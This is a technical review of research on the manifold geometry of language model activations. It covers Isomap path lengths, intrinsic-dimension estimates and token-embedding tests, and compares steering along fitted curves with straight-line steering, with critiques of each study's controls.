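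Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) demonstrated this problem in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*. When they added a little noise to a Swiss roll of 1,000 points, a radius of 5, which had worked well before, produced a map with large folds. They argued that choosing the right radius requires knowing the shape the method is supposed to find.

Isomap's inventors replied that a radius between 4.3 and 4.6 handles the noisy data. They find such a value without knowing the shape by looking for a range of radii in which the graph includes nearly all the points and the map reproduces the path lengths well. For 1,000 points, this worked as long as the noise's standard deviation was below about 12% of the gap between turns. The reply answers the objection for the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. But with a language model's vectors, nobody knows the size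 of the gaps in advance, and there may be no range of radii that works.

### Features as metric spaces

Isomap measures a shape without reference to what the shape represents. Modell and colleagues, who found the bends in the loops of days and months, propose a theory that connects distances along such a shape to distances between the values of a concept. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, years form a line segment, and dates form a loop on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. Categories can form a tree, and a feature that is either present or absent is a single point.

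The theory assumes that an activation is a sum with one term for each feature present in the text, and that each term is a strength multiplied by a unit vector. It concerns the unit vector φ(z) that represents the value z, and it has two hypotheses.

The hypothesis of continuous correspondence requires φ to be continuous and to map different values to different vectors. If the feature's set of values is closed and bounded (strictly, compact), its representation has the same topology. A segment becomes a curve that doesn't cross itself, and a loop remains a loop, though either can stretch and bend.

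The other hypothesis is that cosine similarity reflects distance locally. For values z and z′ that are close enough together,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where d is the feature's own distance and g is a smooth function whose slope at zero, g′(0), is negative. Cosine similarity therefore falls as two values begin to separate, and it falls at the same rate everywhere on the feature.

The theorem states that a path of length L through the feature corresponds to a path of length

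√(−2g′(0)) × L

through the representation. The factor is the same for every path, so shortest paths remain shortest, and geodesic distances agree apart from the choice of unit. In other words, the feature and its representation are isometric up to a constant.

The proof starts from the formula for the distance between unit vectors. Since g(0) = 1,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

A short step of size d in the feature thus becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0)) × d in the representation. If we cut a path of length L into n equal steps, the error in each step is at most proportional to (L/n)², so the total error is at most proportional to L²/n, which goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

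For an example, take dates at angle θ on the yearly cycle and represent them by

φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 4θ, sin 4θ) / √2

This is a circle with an added wave that repeats four times a year. The cosine similarity of two dates separated by θ is (cos θ + cos 4θ)/2, and the theorem's factor is √8.5, or about 2.92.

| Separation | Cosine on a plain circle | Cosine with the added wave | Path length with the added wave |
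|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | −0.15 | 2.29 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 4.58 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 9.16 |

Dates three months apart have a higher cosine similarity than dates six weeks apart, but the path length between two dates is always proportional to the time between them. The theory's main practical lesson is that cosine similarities over short distances can be enough to recover the whole geometry, even if those over long distances are misleading.

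However, the local hypothesis already contains most of the conclusion. It requires short steps to have the right length, up to one constant that is the same everywhere, and the theorem adds these steps up. If cosine similarity fell faster among recent years than among early ones, no single g would fit, and the recent part of the curve would be too long. The theorem doesn't explain why the rate would be constant in a language model, so that explanation has to come from experiments.

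### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested three features. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used the part of GPT-2 small's layer 7 activations that represents the year, extracted with a sparse autoencoder. For colours and dates, they used the first few principal components of embeddings from an OpenAI text-embedding model. They estimated path lengths as Isomap does, using the smallest K that kept the graph connected.

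The years kept their order almost perfectly. Ranking them by path length from 1900 gave a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order. The results for distances varied:

| Feature | Distance assumed for the feature | Linear correlation with path length |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Difference in years | No regular linear relationship |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | 0.99 |
| Dates | Days apart around the calendar | 0.97 |
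| Colours | Angle on the colour wheel | Weak support |

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the scale measures how long before the model's release each year was.

Changing the scale after the first one failed weakens the evidence. Any curve that keeps the years in order is isometric to some scale, because one can number each year by its position along the curve. The logarithmic formula is much less flexible than a scale chosen this way, and its one constant has a rationale, but other formulas that stretch recent years might fit equally well. A stronger test would apply the formula to models from other years, with the constant set in advance to each model's release date. The result for dates is more convincing in this respect, since the ordinary calendar was the obvious scale to try.

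Correlation can also be high without isometry. If path lengths followed the logarithmic scale exactly, their correlation with ordinary differences in years would still be about 0.93, even though some steps are almost six times as long as others. A correlation of 0.97 for dates is therefore consistent with noticeable distortion.

The number of principal components is another choice. The text embeddings looked isometric to a simple loop only after projection to a few dimensions, and the discarded components often had clear structure. Modell and colleagues think that similarity in the model depends on more than position on a colour wheel or in a calendar. For instance, two dates may also be alike because both are public holidays.

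Discarding components with little variance can change path lengths a lot. Suppose a loop consists of a main wave and a second wave that has a quarter of its amplitude and repeats four times as often. The second wave holds only 6% of the variance, but it moves as fast as the main one, so removing it shortens the loop by 29%. If such a wave is stronger in some parts of the loop than in others, removing it also changes the relative distances along it.

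False edges were a problem here too, and Modell and colleagues report that they often had to prune the neighbour graph by hand to get reasonable distances. Someone who expects a loop may prune the edges that contradict it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* avoids the graph by fitting a smooth surface to the average vectors of a concept and adding up 150 short steps along it. It then correlates these path lengths with path lengths between the model's output distributions. It leaves out pairs of points on the same connecting path, because their distances would automatically raise the correlation.

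Comparing path lengths with a model's behaviour also removes the need to choose a scale for the concept. *PersonaManifold* (2026) does this for personas, the characters that a model can play. In three models, distance along the manifold predicted behavioural similarity 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points better than Euclidean distance did. Switching to Mahalanobis distance, which involves no manifold, contributed 2 to 2.5 points of this gain. Adding a neighbour graph contributed another 1 to 1.5, and combining the two contributed the rest. The improvement was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs whose paths deviated most from a straight line, but only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter with the straightest paths, as one would expect if the curvature matters to the model's behaviour.

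### Why a count might need six dimensions

A year or a date is a single quantity, so it is not obvious why a model would store it on a curve that winds through many dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

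When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layers still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line. Such a curve could arise just because nearby counts have similar activations, but changing the count within these six dimensions also changed where the model broke the line, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

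A curve can separate neighbouring character counts better than a straight line can. Because the model normalises its vectors, their direction matters most. Seen from the origin, points on a straight line can spread over at most 180 degrees. For 150 counts, that leaves about 1.2 degrees per character, so neighbouring counts would have a cosine of 0.9998. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would separate them perfectly but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise that leaves more room between neighbouring counts than a line does, without needing very long vectors.

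The compromise explains why cosine similarity can rise again at a distance, as it did in the example with the added wave. Ideally, each count would resemble its close neighbours and be orthogonal to the rest. When Gurnee and colleagues compressed this arrangement into five dimensions, similarity fell below zero as counts moved apart, then became positive again, a pattern they call ringing. Ringing also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the simulated curve resembled the seam of a baseball, much like the loops of colours and dates that Modell and colleagues found.

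A curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width, which the model has to do to detect the end of a line. If each were a single number, a dot product could only multiply them. A count of 45 would score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 3,600 with a width of 80, although the wider line has much more room left. On a curve, an attention head can rotate the counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks when the line is nearly full.

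Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for a count and a width never exceeded about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by one head's query and key matrices brought it close to 1 for counts just below the width. By itself, that head responded similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads used different offsets, and the heads' combined output distinguished the two.

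*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) considers another possible reason for the curvature, which is that it helps a model arrange related manifolds from different domains so that simple mappings connect them.

The curve departs from an ideal helix, at least over a long range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared another model's activations with an idealised helix for counts from 20 to 300 and found an R² of only 0.18. Fine-tuning that model to follow the helix raised the R² to 0.34, but the model's line breaks were then off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on the task itself. Distances along Claude's curve may not be proportional to differences in count. The sparse features that represent higher counts respond to wider ranges, which suggests that one extra character matters less on a long line.

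### A statistical test on token embeddings

Researchers have found smooth curves for single concepts, such as years, dates and character counts, that they isolated from everything else in an activation. These curves don't imply that all of a model's vectors together form a smooth manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested that broader claim on the lookup tables that turn tokens into vectors in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025).

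The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension d, this count grows like r^d when r is small, so doubling r doubles the count on a curve (d = 1) and quadruples it on a surface (d = 2). The slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is therefore the dimension. A significant change in slope at a small radius is evidence that the tokens do not lie on a manifold.

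Some changes in slope have a harmless cause. For example, points scattered across a long, narrow strip look two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested the weaker hypothesis that the points form a fibre bundle, which allows this kind of small-scale spread if it has the same form at every point. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but can't rise, so a significant rise is evidence against the hypothesis.

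They used a significance threshold of 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

A single genuine exception would refute the claim that the whole vocabulary lies on one smooth manifold. But with a threshold of 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral, which is not far from the observed numbers. Robinson and colleagues state that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. Even if those p-values were uncorrected, multiplying each model's smallest one by its number of tokens gives less than 0.01, so at least one rejection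 per model remains significant.

The longer lists of irregular tokens are less certain if their p-values are uncorrected. This would also weaken support for the proposed explanation that irregular tokens often have several meanings or grammatical roles, like "wins", "affect" and "monitor".

The test also can't distinguish a sharp corner from a tight bend. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so a rejection rules out only manifolds whose curvature stays below some limit. Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Tight bends are almost as bad as corners for measuring distance, because they let small errors in the points change the geodesic distance considerably.

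These results concern vectors before the first layer processes them. Mabrok accepts them but proposes that vectors from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth manifold, citing estimates that these vectors occupy only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost all transformers would carry the irregularities through to their outputs. They predict that answers will be less stable when prompts contain irregular tokens, but haven't tested this.

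### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

The evidence Mabrok cites is an estimate of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through six dimensions. Most estimators rely on distances to near neighbours. TwoNN, for example, divides the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the median ratio is 2^(1/d). This is 1.41 in 2 dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.017 in 40, so in high dimensions a small error in the distances can change the estimate a lot.

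The estimate also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) explains that an estimate from a very small neighbourhood mostly measures noise, while the curvature of the manifold distorts an estimate from a large one. A common remedy is to look for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays stable.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows how an estimate of intrinsic dimension can still mislead. In samples of 10,000 words in context, Qwen3-8B's representations of nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension than its representations of prepositions. But the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions, so the gap need not mean that nouns have richer meanings. When the researchers used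 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

This is because occurrences of the same word cluster together. The estimator used 128 neighbours. Each preposition occurred about 230 times on average, so all 128 neighbours could be occurrences of the same preposition, and the estimate measured how context changes one word. Each noun occurred only about four times, so nearly all the neighbours had to be other nouns, and the estimate measured the variety of nouns. Osman and colleagues predicted that the switch between the two begins when the number of occurrences per word falls to the number of neighbours. The prediction held for neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points, and the same pattern appeared in seven other models.

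The participation ratio measures dimension from variance instead of neighbours. It is (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the variances along the principal components, and it equals d if d components have equal variance and the rest have none. With 100 samples it can't exceed 99, whatever the true dimension is. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that it is highly biased in small samples and propose a correction, which gave results independent of sample size on a large language model's activations.

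Estimates can still be informative when researchers compare similar cases. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension around individual text excerpts in three models. In the middle layers, an excerpt's grammatical and surface features, such as parts of speech and sentence length, predicted 44% to 55% of the variance in these estimates. They needed the 1,000 nearest of 15,000 reference texts to get stable estimates, and they note that a stable estimate is not necessarily local.

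Data can have a low intrinsic dimension without forming a manifold. A smooth curve, a branching tree and several crossing lines all have dimension 1 at almost every point, but only the curve is a manifold. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) criticises work that calls neighbour-distance statistics a manifold without recovering geodesics, curvature or topology.

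## Steering along straight lines and along curves

Researchers can test whether later layers treat the points along a curve as intermediate values by moving an activation along it while the model runs and recording the output at each point. Plotting the curve or measuring its length can't show this. If the days of the week lie on a curve that the model uses, moving an activation along it from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way. Moving it along the straight line between the same two points (the chord) should take it outside the region that activations from real inputs occupy and give less orderly answers.

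### Difference-in-means steering

The most common steering method averages the activations of inputs that have some property (μ₁) and of inputs that lack it (μ₀), then adds a multiple of the difference to an activation h:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

The number α sets the strength. Every input gets the same displacement, which is appropriate if the concept is a direction. If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), the step from January to April is (−1, 1). Adding it to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−2, 1). This point is far outside the circle and its angle is closest to June's, so the vector that moves January forward three months moves July back about one month.

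A chord can also skip the values in between. At the last layer, if we ignore the final normalisation, moving along a chord is the primal interpolation described earlier, which averages logits. Suppose the average activations for Monday and Thursday give these logits:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's average | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Thursday's average | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
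| Midpoint | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability at the midpoint | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Tuesday and Wednesday are never the top answer on this chord, and "the" ranks first in the middle, as it did between "Paris" and "Berlin". But if the logits for Monday to Thursday were 8, 7, 4 and 0 at the Monday end and 0, 4, 7 and 8 at the Thursday end, the top answer would pass through all four days in order. So whether a chord skips values depends on how sharply the model separates neighbouring ones.

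### Days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and averaged it over all questions with the same answer. They then reduced these averages, or centroids, to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid. They ordered the days and months along the curve by their angle in the first two components, and supplied the order themselves for letters and ages. They also fitted a second curve to the model's average output distributions.

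They then steered between pairs of answers in 50 steps, along either the curve or the chord, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each value to its neighbour, while steering along the chord made it jump between values that weren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the chord, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day or month, as in the table above.

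They scored each path by measuring how far the output distribution was from the nearest point on the output curve at each of the 50 steps, then adding up the distances. Lower scores mean the outputs look more like those the model produces without steering.

| Task | Score on the chord | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
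| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Part of this advantage follows from the design. The spline passes through every centroid, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday inserts Tuesday's and Wednesday's centroids on the way. If inserting a day's centroid reliably produces that day as the answer, the days must appear in order. The score also favors this order, because the output curve passes through the average outputs for those answers.

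Wurgaft and colleagues used the same prompts, pairs of answers and number of steps for both paths. However, they replaced only the 64 components on the curve, keeping the rest of the prompt's activation, and replaced the whole activation on the chord. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the path's shape.

Their reverse test avoids some of these problems. They chose a series of target distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from the chord. The search did not use the fitted activation curve, but the paths it found matched that curve better than the chord did. The R² for weekdays was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the chord. It was 0.75 compared with 0.32 for months, 0.78 with 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 with 0.24 for ages. This is the study's best evidence that the curvature is a property of the model, since straight paths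 were available and did not produce the target outputs. However, the R² counts only directions in which the fitted curve extends, so the paths may have differed from the curve in other directions.

The study also found that distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three tasks. For straight-line distances, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.89. As with the years in GPT-2, ordered values can give high correlations even when the two distances are not proportional.

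The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 nouns to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a random walk through them, from which it learned which words were neighbours. Moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed only the predicted column, and moving along the other changed only the predicted row. The model could not have learned this grid in training, so word statistics from its training data can't directly explain the layout.

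Another test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a chord, the predicted frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place, whereas along the curve the car moved smoothly uphill. These frames are more convincing than the 0.99 correlation between path lengths on the activation and output curves, which is weak evidence. The researchers defined the "output" as probabilities computed from an activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so the two lengths were bound to be related.

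### From a mean of 300 to a mean of 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the correct intermediate output is known exactly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve.

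To steer the model toward a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, they then took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. Following a spline through the average activations for means between 300 and 700 kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. As with the weekdays, this curve had the advantage of passing through activations that already gave nearly the right output.

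A straight line doesn't have to widen the distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 100, the logit of a number n is −(n − mean)²/20,000, plus a constant. The average of the logits for means 300 and 700 is

−(n − 500)²/20,000 − 2

which is the intended distribution, because the constant −2 cancels in the softmax. The extra width must therefore come from the final normalisation or from logits that don't follow this formula. For example, the model might not lower its logits enough for numbers far from the mean. If they never fell below −5, the midpoint's logits at 300 and 700 would be −2.5 instead of −4. The logit at 500 would still be −2, so the distribution would be almost flat between 300 and 700.

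Wide distributions also occur without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the input from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. Linear steering moves the model outside the family of distributions with standard deviation 100, but perhaps not outside the range of states it reaches on real inputs. Whether a state is "off the manifold" depends on which inputs the researcher used to define the manifold.

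They also tried steering with linear probes, each trained to recognise one value of the mean. Adding the difference between the probes for means of 700 and 300 again distorted the distribution. Adding a direction that blended probes for several means along a smooth curve kept the distribution's width roughly right, but only for means between 300 and 500.

### Curves without a known order

A spline needs a labelled centroid for each value and an order to connect them in. Few people could supply these for traits such as rudeness.

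Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only examples with and without the trait. They use polynomial kernel PCA, which works like PCA on vectors extended with products of their coordinates. They average each class in this extended space, take a straight step from one average towards the other, and estimate which activation corresponds to the point they reach. Products of coordinates are not linear, so a straight step in the extended space becomes a curved one in the original space.

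The curved method did better than linear (difference-in-means) steering in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in 5, and tied in one. The comparisons covered eight traits in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. In Llama, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. But linear steering raised Llama's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for the curved method.

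The researchers varied the strength of both methods and, for the multiple-choice traits, reported each method's largest effect. This is fairer than comparing them at the same α, which means different things in the two spaces. In Phi, linear steering moved each of the four multiple-choice traits by less than 3 points, so the range of strengths may have been too low for it.

Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their measurement doesn't establish this. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a short code and expand them again, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points by the straight-line distance between their codes. They treat ratios that differ from 1 as evidence that the space isn't flat. However, they measured the path in units of activation space and the straight line in units of the code. If the activations lay on a flat plane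 and expanding the code tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3.

A separate test used artificial data placed on spheres of known curvature. Linear steering and the curved method did about equally well on nearly flat data, but linear steering did worse than the curved method as curvature and steering strength increased. In this test, the curved method built its results mainly from weighted averages of training points, which limits how far it can stray at high strengths, while linear steering has no such limit.

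In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) look for shortest paths under a learned metric. They train a small encoder network so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the distance between the model's output distributions over a list of relevant tokens, such as the days of the week. A step in activation space is long if it moves the encoding far. To find a path, they start with points on a chord and adjust them to minimize the total length. The method needs the list of tokens, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. It approximates pulling the output metric back through the network, with less computation.

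They reused Wurgaft and colleagues' four tasks and again measured how far the outputs were from an output curve, on a different scale.

| Task | Chord | Labelled spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

This time, the chord and the spline both changed only the 64 components, and the spline's large advantage disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because the intervention barely worked in this set-up. At the end of the weekday paths, the target day had a probability of only 0.05, and a weekday was the model's top answer at just 4% to 5% of the points along those paths.

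The learned path reached its target more often, but it replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, which Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison unequal. Learned metrics restricted to the 64 components did no better than the chord. They propose a chord through all 4,096 dimensions as a control for future work. This control matters because the search for the learned path begins on a chord and may not move far from it. On the age task, the learned path passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline.

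For weekdays, they also computed the output metric exactly instead of using the encoder. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the encoder is accurate, but the paths would also agree if both searches had simply stayed close to the straight line between the endpoints.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network to move activations in several small steps, without specifying a curve in advance. The learned paths start in a shared direction and then bend towards different regions for different concepts. This suggests that curved paths can be useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the model's own activations lie along them.

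### When a straight line is enough

A chord approximates a curve well over short distances. On a circle of radius 1, the gap between chord and circle is at most about 0.03 for points 30 degrees apart, 0.29 for points 90 degrees apart, and 1 for opposite points. Halving a small angle cuts the gap to about a quarter, so several short straight steps can follow a curve closely if one recomputes the direction at each step. *PersonaManifold* shows the same pattern for personas. The straight and curved steering routes almost coincided where path length and straight-line distance were nearly equal, and the paper suggests using the ratio of these two lengths to decide whether a curved route is worth using.

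In many uses of steering, only the final output matters. Someone who wants a more polite answer applies one step of a chosen strength and doesn't care what the model would have said at half that strength. The evidence for steering along curves comes mostly from days, numbers and other ordered values, where intermediate outputs are easy to define. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain to be tested. Park and colleagues found in their experiments that a single direction worked well for contrasts between two values, such as "king" and "queen".

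When linear steering fails, curvature of the activations may not be the cause. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the problem to a small part of the steering vector. The paper measures how strongly a model's behaviour reacts to slight changes in the vector and finds a few "sharp" directions in which tiny changes have large, erratic effects. Removing these from a steering vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings and kept its cosine with the original above 0.974, but the sensitivity of behaviour along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases. If a straight vector is much more reliable without these directions, some failures that look like evidence of a curved manifold may be due to noise in estimating the vector.

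### Controls for flexible curves

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) steers text-to-image models along curves. It learns a curve γ and a position z on it for each activation, then adds γ(z + α) − γ(z). If γ is straight, this reduces to adding a fixed vector times α, so linear steering is a special case. The curved method should therefore fit its training data at least as well as the linear one, and only results on new data can show that it is better. Raval and colleagues set aside 500 new examples per trait for evaluation, while Wurgaft and colleagues drew their steering prompts from the same questions they had used to compute the centroids.

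For ordered concepts, a stronger test would be to leave out a value when fitting the curve. For example, one could fit the weekday curve without Wednesday and check whether steering to points between Tuesday and Thursday still makes the model answer Wednesday. Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test on probes, estimating the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for neighbouring means and comparing it with one trained directly. They did not report the equivalent test for steering along the spline.

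The main comparisons in these studies were with straight lines or other fitted curves, never random ones. Two further controls would test whether the curve matters beyond the centroids it passes through. The first would connect the centroids in order with straight segments. If the outputs were just as natural, the smooth bends between neighbouring centroids would add nothing. The second would fit an equally flexible curve through the same centroids in a shuffled order. Each centroid produces its own answer, so the answers would probably follow the shuffled order, and the informative points are those between centroids. If the outputs there were natural on the original curve but not on the shuffled one, that would be evidence that the model itself places neighbouring values along a continuous path.
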